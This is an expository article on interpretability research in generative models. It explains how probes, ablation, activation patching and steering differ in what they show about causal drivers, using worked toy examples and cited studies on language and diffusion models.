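# Causal Control and Probe Readout in Neural Generative Models

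## What a model produces, what it can be made to produce, and what drives it

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data, such as text, pictures or video, from an input and random numbers. To do this, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, read these lists, usually by training a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as the tense of a sentence or the position of a piece on a board. They also change the numbers and observe the effect on the output.

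Either kind of result is easy to over-interpret. A classifier may predict a property perfectly from numbers that nothing later in the network depends on. A forced change may produce a striking output through a mechanism that the network never uses ordinarily. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims by Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Observations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about an edit's average effect on a measured behaviour over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims, about what the model would have produced on the same prompt under an edit that nobody made, remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

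### From input to output

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in vectors of numbers, one for each position in the text or image, and passes on new ones. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, or activation. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, study language models that do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of written words, and they express the whole chain in two equations:

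H_t = f_t(H_1, …, H_{t−1}, x, ε_t)

Y = g(H_1, …, H_T, x, ε_Y)

Here x is the input, H_t is the hidden state at step t, and Y is the output. The ε terms are random draws, and the functions f_t and g are the trained network. Together, x and the draws determine every hidden state and the output. Other generative models fit the same form and differ mainly in where the random draws enter.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In the standard design, the same text always produces the same hidden states. But each drawn token becomes part of the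 text, so a chance draw early in a sentence can change the hidden states at every later position.

Diffusion models, which produce images and video, work by denoising. *Image Generation Models* (2026) credits the original design to Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and traces the inspiration to physics. In training, a program mixes Gaussian noise into a real image x_0 in many small steps until nothing of the picture remains. After t steps the image is x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ε is noise and ᾱ_t shrinks towards 0 as t grows. The network receives x_t and t and learns to estimate the noise, written as ε_θ(x_t, t) in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026). To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, x_T, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats until a clean image remains. In a text-to-image model, the prompt enters the network at every step.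 Generating one picture therefore takes many passes through the same network, and each hidden state is identified by its denoising step as well as its layer and position. The randomness comes from the starting noise and, in many samplers, from a little fresh noise added at each step.

### Three definitions

A model's natural outputs are the distribution p(y | x) over outputs y that it produces without intervention on its internals, for a stated set of inputs x and stated sampling settings. The definition includes the sampling settings because they change the distribution. For example, given the same logits, a sampler that always takes the most probable token produces only one output for each input.

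The reachable set contains every output that someone can obtain from x with some intervention u from a stated class U:

R(x, U) = { y : for some u in U, the model run on x under u produces y }

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies this notion from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with guiding machines and processes, to dialogues with language and image models. The input u may be a prompt, a change to the activations or any other setting that a user or designer can adjust. The output y may be a measurement, such as the length of a text or the number of cars in a picture. The set is defined only for a stated U, and widening U can only add to it. A softmax gives every token some chance, so strictly speaking a language model could reach any string without intervention. Cheng and colleagues, who estimate these sets by sampling, disregard outcomes whose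 probability falls below a chosen threshold.

A causal driver is a hidden state S, or a part of one, for which

p(y | x, do(S = s))

varies as s ranges over the values that S takes in normal operation. The expression do(S = s) is Pearl's notation. It means that an experimenter overwrites S with s, whatever the network had computed there, and lets the rest of the chain run as usual. Merely selecting the runs in which S happened to equal s would not do, because those runs differ from the others in further respects as well.

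A single successful intervention on S, however extreme the forced value s, proves that an output is reachable. It provides little evidence of whether S is a driver unless the network produces s by itself on some input in the stated set. This restriction matters in practice because, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports, edited hidden states often fall outside the natural distribution across a wide range of intervention methods. Such a departure may be harmless if its direction does not affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses "pernicious" for departures that activate hidden pathways and so produce the intended behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses. When two parts of a hidden state rise and fall together on real inputs, replacing only one of them, even with a natural value, can produce a combination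 that never occurs on those inputs.

### An invented example

A made-up language model completes prompts about the sky using a vocabulary of three words: blue, grey and green. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, s and r. The number s is 1 after prompts that describe clear weather and −1 after prompts that describe cloud. The number r is 1 if the prompt names a city and 0 otherwise. The last layer computes a logit of s for blue, −s for grey, and −2 + max(0, r − 2) for green. For a prompt that mentions a cloudless night over Lisbon, s = 1 and r = 1.

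| Hidden state | Blue | Grey | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, r = 1: no edit | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| s = −1, r = 1: s takes its value from cloudy prompts | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| s = 1, r = 0: r takes its value from prompts without a city | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| s = 1, r = 9: a value that no prompt produces | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.980 |

The top row gives the natural outputs for this prompt. A word counts as reachable if its probability is at least 0.5 under some allowed edit or with no edit. If U contains only edits that set s or r to values found on real prompts, the reachable set is blue and grey. If U allows edits that set s or r to any number, green is also reachable.

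The number s drives the model's output, since moving it between its two natural values reverses the odds of blue and grey. The number r does not, because its natural values, 0 and 1, give identical distributions, even though setting r to 9 makes green almost certain. An experimenter who tried only r = 9 would see a large effect and wrongly conclude that r drives the model's normal output.

### Four operations on hidden states

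A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's hidden states without changing the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear form as g(Wh + b), where h is a hidden state, W and b are learned from labelled examples, and g converts the raw score into a prediction. A property counts as decodable when the probe beats a stated baseline, for instance the accuracy of a similar probe trained on random labels. In the invented model, a probe would predict from r, without error, whether the prompt names a city.

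Ablation means removing or neutralising a component of a hidden state and then running the rest of the network. The experimenter may overwrite the component with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. But the average can also be a value that no prompt produces. If half the prompts in the invented example describe cloud, the average of s is 0, which never occurs for a single prompt, and blue and grey both come out at 0.468.

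Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from a run on another input. To find where a language model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save a hidden state, write it into the Colosseum run and check whether the logits move from Rome towards Paris. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model handles language.

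Steering changes a hidden state h to h + αv during generation, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction v is often the difference between the average hidden states on two contrasting sets of examples. The method does not keep the result within the natural range, as when steering raises r from 1 to 9.

Information that a probe can decode from a model's hidden states may have little effect on the model's behavior. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines two-layer networks, with one attention head per layer, that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets, but ablating the directions they found had almost no effect. Performance collapsed when the experimenters cut a single attention link, which carries the identity of the bracket at the top of the stack. Whether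 larger networks behave the same way is an open question.

Hidden states can also affect a model's output when probes decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, patching the hidden states at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes could decode the count there only weakly. In the final layers, probe accuracy at those positions rose above 90 per cent, but patching them no longer had any effect. A plausible explanation is that the network had by then moved the information to the position from which it produces its answer. A better probe would not show which states affect the output, because two networks can have the same hidden states but use different parts of them.

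### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

Ablation tests necessity. If a behaviour fails without S, it depended on S. Patching can test necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, from a corrupted one, on which it does not. Copying a hidden state from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary for the behaviour. Copying a hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They call this second direction "denoising", which is unrelated to denoising in diffusion models. Steering that produces a behaviour is also evidence of sufficiency, at the steering strength used.

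Barez and colleagues define scores for necessity and sufficiency. Let M measure performance on the behaviour. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of average M after replacing S to average M in the untouched model. Sufficiency is the ratio of average M after replacing everything except S to average M in the untouched model. The two scores can disagree, and two small circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda show why.

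Suppose a component C produces the behaviour only when both A and B are in their clean state. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupt, so the sufficiency test misses both. Now suppose C needs only one of the two. Restoring either brings the behaviour back, but corrupting either has no effect because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who ran only necessity tests would dismiss both components, even though the behaviour depends on at least one of them being clean.

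Real networks contain backup components. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, a language model can predict "Mary" with the help of a few attention heads, components that move information between positions. When researchers ablate those heads, backup heads that normally contribute little become active and produce the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The ablation still showed that the original heads mattered, but it captured less than a third of their effect.

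If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use the ablated part. Li and colleagues set one latent reasoning step at a time to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the answer changed in around 10 to 20 per cent of cases or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the rate stayed mostly below 10 per cent. Answers changed less often with stronger underlying models. These models may rely less on any one step, or they may hold the same information in several places, and the rate of changed answers alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

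Redundancy also matters for defining a driver. If components A and B are redundant, varying A alone doesn't change the output while B carries the signal. A's effect appears on inputs where B doesn't carry the signal, or when the experimenter varies both together. A claim that S is a driver therefore has to specify which inputs it covers and exactly what S includes.

A sufficiency test can also mislead, because a hidden state from a late layer carries the results of everything before it. In another hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, although in a normal run the neuron could not have produced that output without the head.

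### Holding the random draws fixed

The three definitions concern distributions, or outcomes above some probability, so an experimenter can test them by taking fresh samples before and after an edit. Fresh samples do not show whether the edit changed one particular output, because independent draws can differ by chance. In the invented model, changing r from 1 to 0 has no effect, but a word drawn before the edit and another drawn independently after it would still differ about 27 per cent of the time. An experimenter might wrongly attribute those differences to the edit.

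A diffusion model's random numbers come from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed. If a run with an edit and a run without it use the same seed, they start from the same noise and receive the same fresh noise at each step, as long as the edit doesn't change how many random draws the sampler makes. Any difference between the two images then comes from the edit.

Language models need a further choice, because there are several ways to draw a token from a list of probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds to each token's logit ℓ_v an independent random number g_v from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution in the statistics of extreme values, and outputs the token with the highest total:

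y = argmax over v of (ℓ_v + g_v)

The winner is distributed exactly according to the softmax probabilities, and all the randomness is in the g_v, which the experimenter can store and replay. Suppose that in the invented model the draws are 0.2 for blue, 1.5 for grey and 0.3 for green. With s = 1, the totals are 1.2, 0.5 and −1.7, and the model outputs blue. With s = −1 and the same draws, the totals are −0.8, 2.5 and −1.7, and the model outputs grey.

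Reusing an ordinary sampler's seed after an edit can change the sampled token even when the edit makes that token more likely relative to every alternative. One common method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token under a random point. Suppose blue, grey and green have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the point falls at 0.75, on grey. An edit changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Grey is now more likely relative to both blue and green, yet the same point falls on green. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) shows that sampling with fixed Gumbel noise prevents this, because the outcome can change only if some alternative has become more likely relative to the observed one.

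The two samplers' distributions match each other before and after every edit, so comparing them cannot show which set of counterfactuals is correct. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this and defend Gumbel noise by its simplicity and by precedent in research on decision-making. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) instead gives counterfactual distributions the same form as observational ones, at least when one conditions only on the root variable of the causal model, so on its account fresh sampling would already give the counterfactual distribution. Replaying the noise is still the more useful convention for comparing a sentence before and after an edit, because an edit with no effect then leaves the sentence unchanged.

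*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the replay to student writing. A program changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the noise behind a reference text, so that the new text stays close to the reference. If nobody stored the noise, researchers can sample values that would have made the model choose each observed token. Ravfogel and colleagues did this to measure the side effects of edits to two language models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. For each edit, they generated 500 continuations of Wikipedia openings, inferred noise that fitted them, and replayed it through the edited model.

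The most precise edits used MEMIT, a method that rewrites a fact in a network's weights. Even these edits changed text unrelated to the fact, leaving the new sentences at an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent from the originals. When 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris were replayed through a model edited to place it in Rome, 54.6 per cent of the results named Rome and the rest still named Paris. Other parts of the sentences changed too, because each token becomes input for the next, and small differences in wording soon added up to a different meaning.

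## Two networks that no probe can tell apart

Suppose a property s of the input is +1 or −1, equally often, and two made-up networks both compute the hidden state (h1, h2) = (s, s). Each network then answers yes or no. The logit of yes is 3·h1 in network A and 3·h2 in network B. The logit of no is always 0, so the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Both networks therefore answer yes with probability 0.953 when s = +1 and 0.047 when s = −1.

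Networks A and B have identical hidden states and answer probabilities. In both, a probe can predict s without error from h1, h2 or their sum. The networks differ only in how they use the hidden state, and the table shows which edits reveal this difference on an input with s = +1.

| Edit | Hidden state | Yes in A | Yes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Patch both numbers from a run with s = −1 | (−1, −1) | 0.047 | 0.047 |
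| Replace both numbers with their averages | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Patch only h2 from a run with s = −1 | (1, −1) | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Patch only h1 from a run with s = −1 | (−1, 1) | 0.047 | 0.953 |

Patching or ablating the whole hidden state has the same effect in both networks. These interventions show that the pair (h1, h2) drives the answer, but not which of the two numbers does. Finding that out requires changing one number while holding the other fixed. No ordinary input produces the resulting combination, but that is harmless here because the formulas for the logits are known.

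### Why more recordings would not help

Let h be the hidden state, z the label that the probe g tries to predict, and F the computation that turns h into the output. Then

probe accuracy = P(g(h) = z)

effect of replacing h with h′ = F(h′) − F(h)

A probe's accuracy depends only on the joint distribution of hidden states and labels, not on F. If two networks have the same hidden states, each probe is equally accurate on both, whatever they compute from those states.

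Recording the outputs as well adds some information about F, but only at hidden states that actually occur. In the example there are two of these, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every network with the logit

3·(a·h1 + (1 − a)·h2)

gives the same outputs at both points, for any value of a. Network A has a = 1 and network B has a = 0. With a = 0.5 the network uses both numbers equally, and patching h2 alone would move the probability of yes to 0.5. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when several values of it fit all the available observations equally well. Here a is non-identifiable from ordinary runs, and a million more of them would leave it so.

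*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a related case within a single network. The network copies an input of 0 or 1 into two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests an explanation by setting every node outside it to 0 and checking that the outputs stay the same. Either node alone passes this test, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest explanation leaves a tie between the single nodes. Intervening on one node at a time supports the explanation that includes both. If the input is 1 and the researcher forces either node to 0, the output remains 1, and only the two-node explanation predicts this whichever node is forced.

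In a language model, the competing explanations may involve concepts that nobody has thought to label. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* considers activations that correlate with a model's refusal to answer. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, which would explain the correlation equally well.

### Steering with half the weight on nothing

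One way to test a probe is to steer along its direction. If the output changes, that might suggest the probe has found what the network uses. In the two-number example, a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights puts equal weight on h1 and h2, because an even split minimizes the penalty. Its direction is proportional to (0.5, 0.5). Adding −4 times this vector to the hidden state (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), and the probability of yes in network A falls from 0.953 to 0.047.

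The steering works, but half the probe's weight is on h2, which A does not use. Applying only the h1 part of the push still lowers the probability to 0.047, while applying only the h2 part leaves it at 0.953. Successful steering therefore shows that the output depends on something in the direction, but not that the network uses everything the probe reads. A probe with all its weight on h2 would be just as accurate, yet steering along its direction would not change A's output.

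*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) reports a similar mixture in a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were often not the ones that changed the model's answers, and telling the two kinds apart required intervening on the features.

### Control tasks

Researchers first worried about a different problem, that a probe might be accurate only because of its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word by vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from these vectors, choosing among 45 tags. A large probe with enough examples might memorise which tag goes with which word.

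To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the tags had nothing to do with grammar, a probe could predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
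|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on random tags. Dropout, a common method of restraining a network by randomly switching off units in training, did not help here. On a second task, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, a large probe scored 92.3 per cent on the real links and 93.0 per cent on the control.

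Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it to guess the part of speech.

Control tasks have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper explains the result by questioning the assumption that random labels keep the network's own information out of it. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to design a control task for properties of whole sentences, because the method relies on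 memorising individual words.

Researchers still adapt the idea to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions in the chain succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, so they must have used more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

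### Probing as a measure of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that a probe should be weak. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of T, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but it is never greater than a probe's average prediction loss, called cross-entropy. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex.

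The same framework has the awkward implication that a perfect probe of BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its vectors. Since processing can't add information about T, the vectors contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract the information, although they did not define ease.

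Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context reduced it by a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish, the estimated gain from context was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so this result shows how much the estimates depend on what a probe can learn from limited data. For grammatical dependencies, BERT did better in every language, by at most about 12 per cent.

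Pimentel and colleagues also asked why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising words. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, so the two camps are closer than this objection suggests.

Neither measure distinguishes network A from network B. Selectivity is the same in both because their hidden states are the same. h1 and h2 each carry all the information about s, exactly one bit, so once either is known the other adds nothing. This is true even though each network uses only one of the two numbers.

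### Properties that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) changed what networks were trained on to test whether they use the information that probes can decode from them. The networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Earlier work had found that probes could decode properties such as tense from such networks.

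Ravichander and colleagues selected the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense was constant, it could not help a network choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then probed both networks for tense on separate sentences, using different verbs in the probe's training and test sets.

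For a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states, the probe reached 82.93 per cent accuracy after mixed-tense training and 82.79 per cent after past-tense training. Chance was 50 per cent. Probes for the number of the subject and of the object were also about equally accurate whether or not the property could have helped in training.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier system had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.75 per cent after mixed-tense training and 63.07 per cent after past-tense training. Both figures were still above chance and close to each other.

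The rule for labelling tense agreed with the original probing labels on only 89.37 per cent of sentences, so some variation in tense probably survived the selection. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which networks received two strings of letters and decided whether both began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, where it had no relation to the answer. A probe could still detect c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states solved the task equally well but retained less information about c, which suggests that spare capacity leads a network to retain information that the task doesn't require.

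These experiments show that a property can be decodable even when the task does not require it, but not that the property had no effect on the trained networks' outputs. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to a change of tense in some arbitrary way, and testing this would require an intervention.

### Whether better probes solve the problem

Strict controls, simple probes and held-out data each strengthen the claim that the hidden states contain the property in readable form. A defender of probing could go further and argue that these faults come from poor practice, and that a probe that succeeds under those conditions should be good evidence of what the network uses.

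A probe that does better on a trained network than on copies with random weights has found structure that comes from training. This is a demanding test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes for the sentiment of film reviews on BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the results from the middle layers were distinguishable.

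Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, isolate what the language model contributes to a probe's accuracy. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text contained the first and last grid for each program but none in between. A probe then tried to decode the missing grids, once under the true meanings of the commands and once under altered meanings. If the altered version is at least as easy to probe in principle and the probe still does better on the true one, the model must have contributed. They found such a contribution. This result shows that the training data causally affects the hidden states, but it does not establish whether the hidden states affect the output.

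Even a simple probe can read information that the network doesn't use. In network A, h2 is as simple to read as any number could be, yet the network doesn't use it. Simple probes are still appealing because later layers can easily pick up information that a linear probe can read, whereas a complex probe may compute something that the network never does. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against complexity, since a researcher can game either one alone.

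Held-out data can show whether a probe has memorised its training examples, but they can't distinguish A from B, because new inputs of the same kind produce the same two hidden states in both networks. If an unusual input happened to produce (1, −1), A would answer yes and B no, but the probe's accuracy would still be the same for both.

A large network can show the same gap between probe accuracy and causal effect. In Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers. Intervening at one layer at a time had the largest effect at layer 5. Because accuracy was already perfect at every layer, a better probe could not have singled out layer 5.

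### What a probe can support

A successful probe is evidence that the hidden states carry information about the property, beyond whatever the baseline accounts for. It is also evidence that the information is accessible to that type of probe with that number of examples. If a linear probe fails at one layer and succeeds at a later one, the network has probably made the property easier to read in between, even if nothing later uses it.

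A third use of probes is to predict a property on similar inputs, which requires no causal claim. A probe that reliably detects a property can serve as a monitor in network A even if it reads only h2. It stays reliable as long as h2 tracks s. If new inputs break that link, the probe will fail while the network's answers stay the same.

Probe results have also helped engineers. Belinkov describes work in which probes and other methods suggested that the lower layers of language models mostly handle local patterns. Cao and colleagues then built a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately.

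A probe can also suggest where to intervene. Giulianelli and colleagues, in work that Belinkov reviews, trained a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They used it to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model's grammar improved on sentences designed to test agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. Elazar and colleagues removed the properties their probes read, a method called amnesic probing, and found that doing so did not always reduce performance much, even when the probe was accurate. Models may still be more likely to use a property that a probe can decode, since Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to rely on properties that were easier to extract.

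A probe can fail even when the network uses the property. The probe may have been trained on too few examples or applied to the wrong layer or position. The property may also be encoded in a form that the probe cannot read. Suppose h1 and h2 are each independently +1 or −1, and the property is their product. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, but later layers could compute the product exactly and base every answer on it.

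Failure to detect a signal is stronger evidence of its absence when the same method detects signals known to be present. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) searched a language model's hidden states for the continuation of a path the model had not chosen. A first probe got both members of a matched pair right in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion then redesigned the test so that knowing the choice could not reveal the answer. Accuracy was 52.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, although the method passed its checks on known signals. Sion concludes only that this method did not detect the unchosen path under these conditions, and leaves open whether the model represents it in some other form.

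## Image models: what prompts produce and what internal changes reach

An image model may fail to produce a picture from a prompt but produce it after a small change to its hidden states. The picture is then in the model's reachable set but not among its natural outputs for that prompt. The change may have used something the model had already learned, or it may have supplied what the model lacked.

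Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied such a case in small diffusion models that draw coloured circles. They generated all the training data, so they knew exactly which pictures each model had not been trained on.

### Small blue circles

Each image measured 32 by 32 pixels and showed one circle at a random position. The circles were red or blue and large or small, and a program drew 2,048 images of each of the four classes. The models trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, but never on small blue ones. A model that had learned to vary colour and size independently should be able to draw small blue circles.

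Each prompt consisted of four numbers, three for the amounts of red, green and blue and one for the size. Small embedding networks converted these numbers into a conditioning vector, which guided the denoising. To score the generated images, Park and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise colour and size, and it made no errors on held-out images. They plotted each stage of a model's training as a point in a plane they call the concept space, with colour accuracy on one axis and size accuracy on the other.

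Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the familiar classes. The class depended on the concept signal, |∂G(z)/∂z_i|, which measures how much the image changes when one property z_i changes. Here G is the program that turns the properties z into an image. The models drew large blue circles when red and blue contrasted strongly, and small red circles when the two sizes differed strongly. Later in training, the outputs turned sharply towards small blue circles.

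A simple equation reproduces these curves. It treats learning as the pursuit of a target that moves from the familiar class z̃ to the correct class ẑ:

d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

Here t̂ is the time at which the model learns the concept. The equation describes the shape of the curves but doesn't explain it, because the starting class and the timing are inputs. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reproduces the same behaviour in a linear regression model. It also uses a two-layer network to predict that the error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again, and confirms this in text-conditioned diffusion models. These results support the account of how the curves arise, which is separate from the claim that the models have hidden capabilities.

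### Turning up the blue

Park and colleagues suspected that at the sharp turn a model could already draw small blue circles, although ordinary prompts did not yet produce them. They tested this in two ways on copies of the models saved during training.

The first method, overprompting, exaggerates the request. For example, when blue in the training data centred on (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers prompted with five colours ranging from that value to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) and reported the best accuracy among them.

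The second changes the conditioning vector c for a small blue circle:

c′ = c + α·c_blue − β·c_large

Here c_blue is the component of c along the vector for an intense blue, and c_large is the component along the vector for a large circle. Park and colleagues tried four values of α, from 0.1 to 4, and four of β, from 0.1 to 1. Setting α = 4 multiplies the blue component by five, and, if the two directions are orthogonal, setting β = 1 removes the large-circle component.

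| Method | When small blue circles appear, over five runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | After about 8,000 training steps in some runs, not at all in others |
| Overprompting | From about 6,000 steps, consistently |
| Change to the conditioning vector | From about 6,000 steps, consistently |

Both methods began to work at about the time the curve turned. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely, helped only after this point.

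The five colours in the overprompting test include the ordinary one, so the best of the five can never score below an ordinary prompt. Taking the best score could shift the apparent starting point slightly, but it can't explain consistent success at a stage when ordinary prompts fail.

Park and colleagues suggest that the denoising network learns to draw the combination first and that the embedding of the prompt catches up later. To test this, they inserted the embedding networks from the end of training into earlier copies of the same model. In some runs, this produced small blue circles at about the stage when the other methods began to work, which supports the explanation. In other runs it did not.

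Experiments with less tidy data gave similar results. Park and colleagues trained models on circles and triangles, omitting the colour from half the prompts for red triangles, and then asked for blue triangles. Overprompting reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. They also trained a model on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, leaving out all women in hats. Ordinary prompts had not produced a woman in a hat after 2 million steps, but changes to the conditioning vector began to raise accuracy at about 500,000 steps.

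### Whether the model already had it

Park and colleagues define a model as capable of altering a concept if it can start from any class seen in training and produce a class that differs only in that concept. The definition does not restrict how anyone elicits the output, so a model has a capability if some intervention in an unspecified class U can produce the required output. If U included every possible edit, every network would have the capability, because an experimenter could overwrite the last layer with a finished drawing of a small blue circle. Saying that a model has a capability is informative only if the edits in U are too weak to supply the picture themselves.

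The edits in these experiments were weak. A choice among 16 settings of α and β conveys at most four bits, and a choice among five prompts about 2.3, whereas each image has 3,072 numbers. The change to the conditioning vector also only rescales parts that the prompt had already put there. Most importantly, the same edits failed on copies of the model from earlier in training. If the edits alone could produce the circles, they should have worked on those copies too.

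The network may have responded too weakly to the requested colour, which would explain the results. Suppose it colours small circles with blueness g·b, where b is the blueness requested and g is a strength learned in training, and that the classifier counts anything above 0.6 as blue. With g = 0.5, an ordinary request of b = 1 gives 0.5 and fails, but an exaggerated request of b = 2 gives 1.0 and succeeds. With g = 0, as might happen early in training, no request succeeds. If so, the model had already learned to draw small circles in different colours, and the edit corrected the strength of its response.

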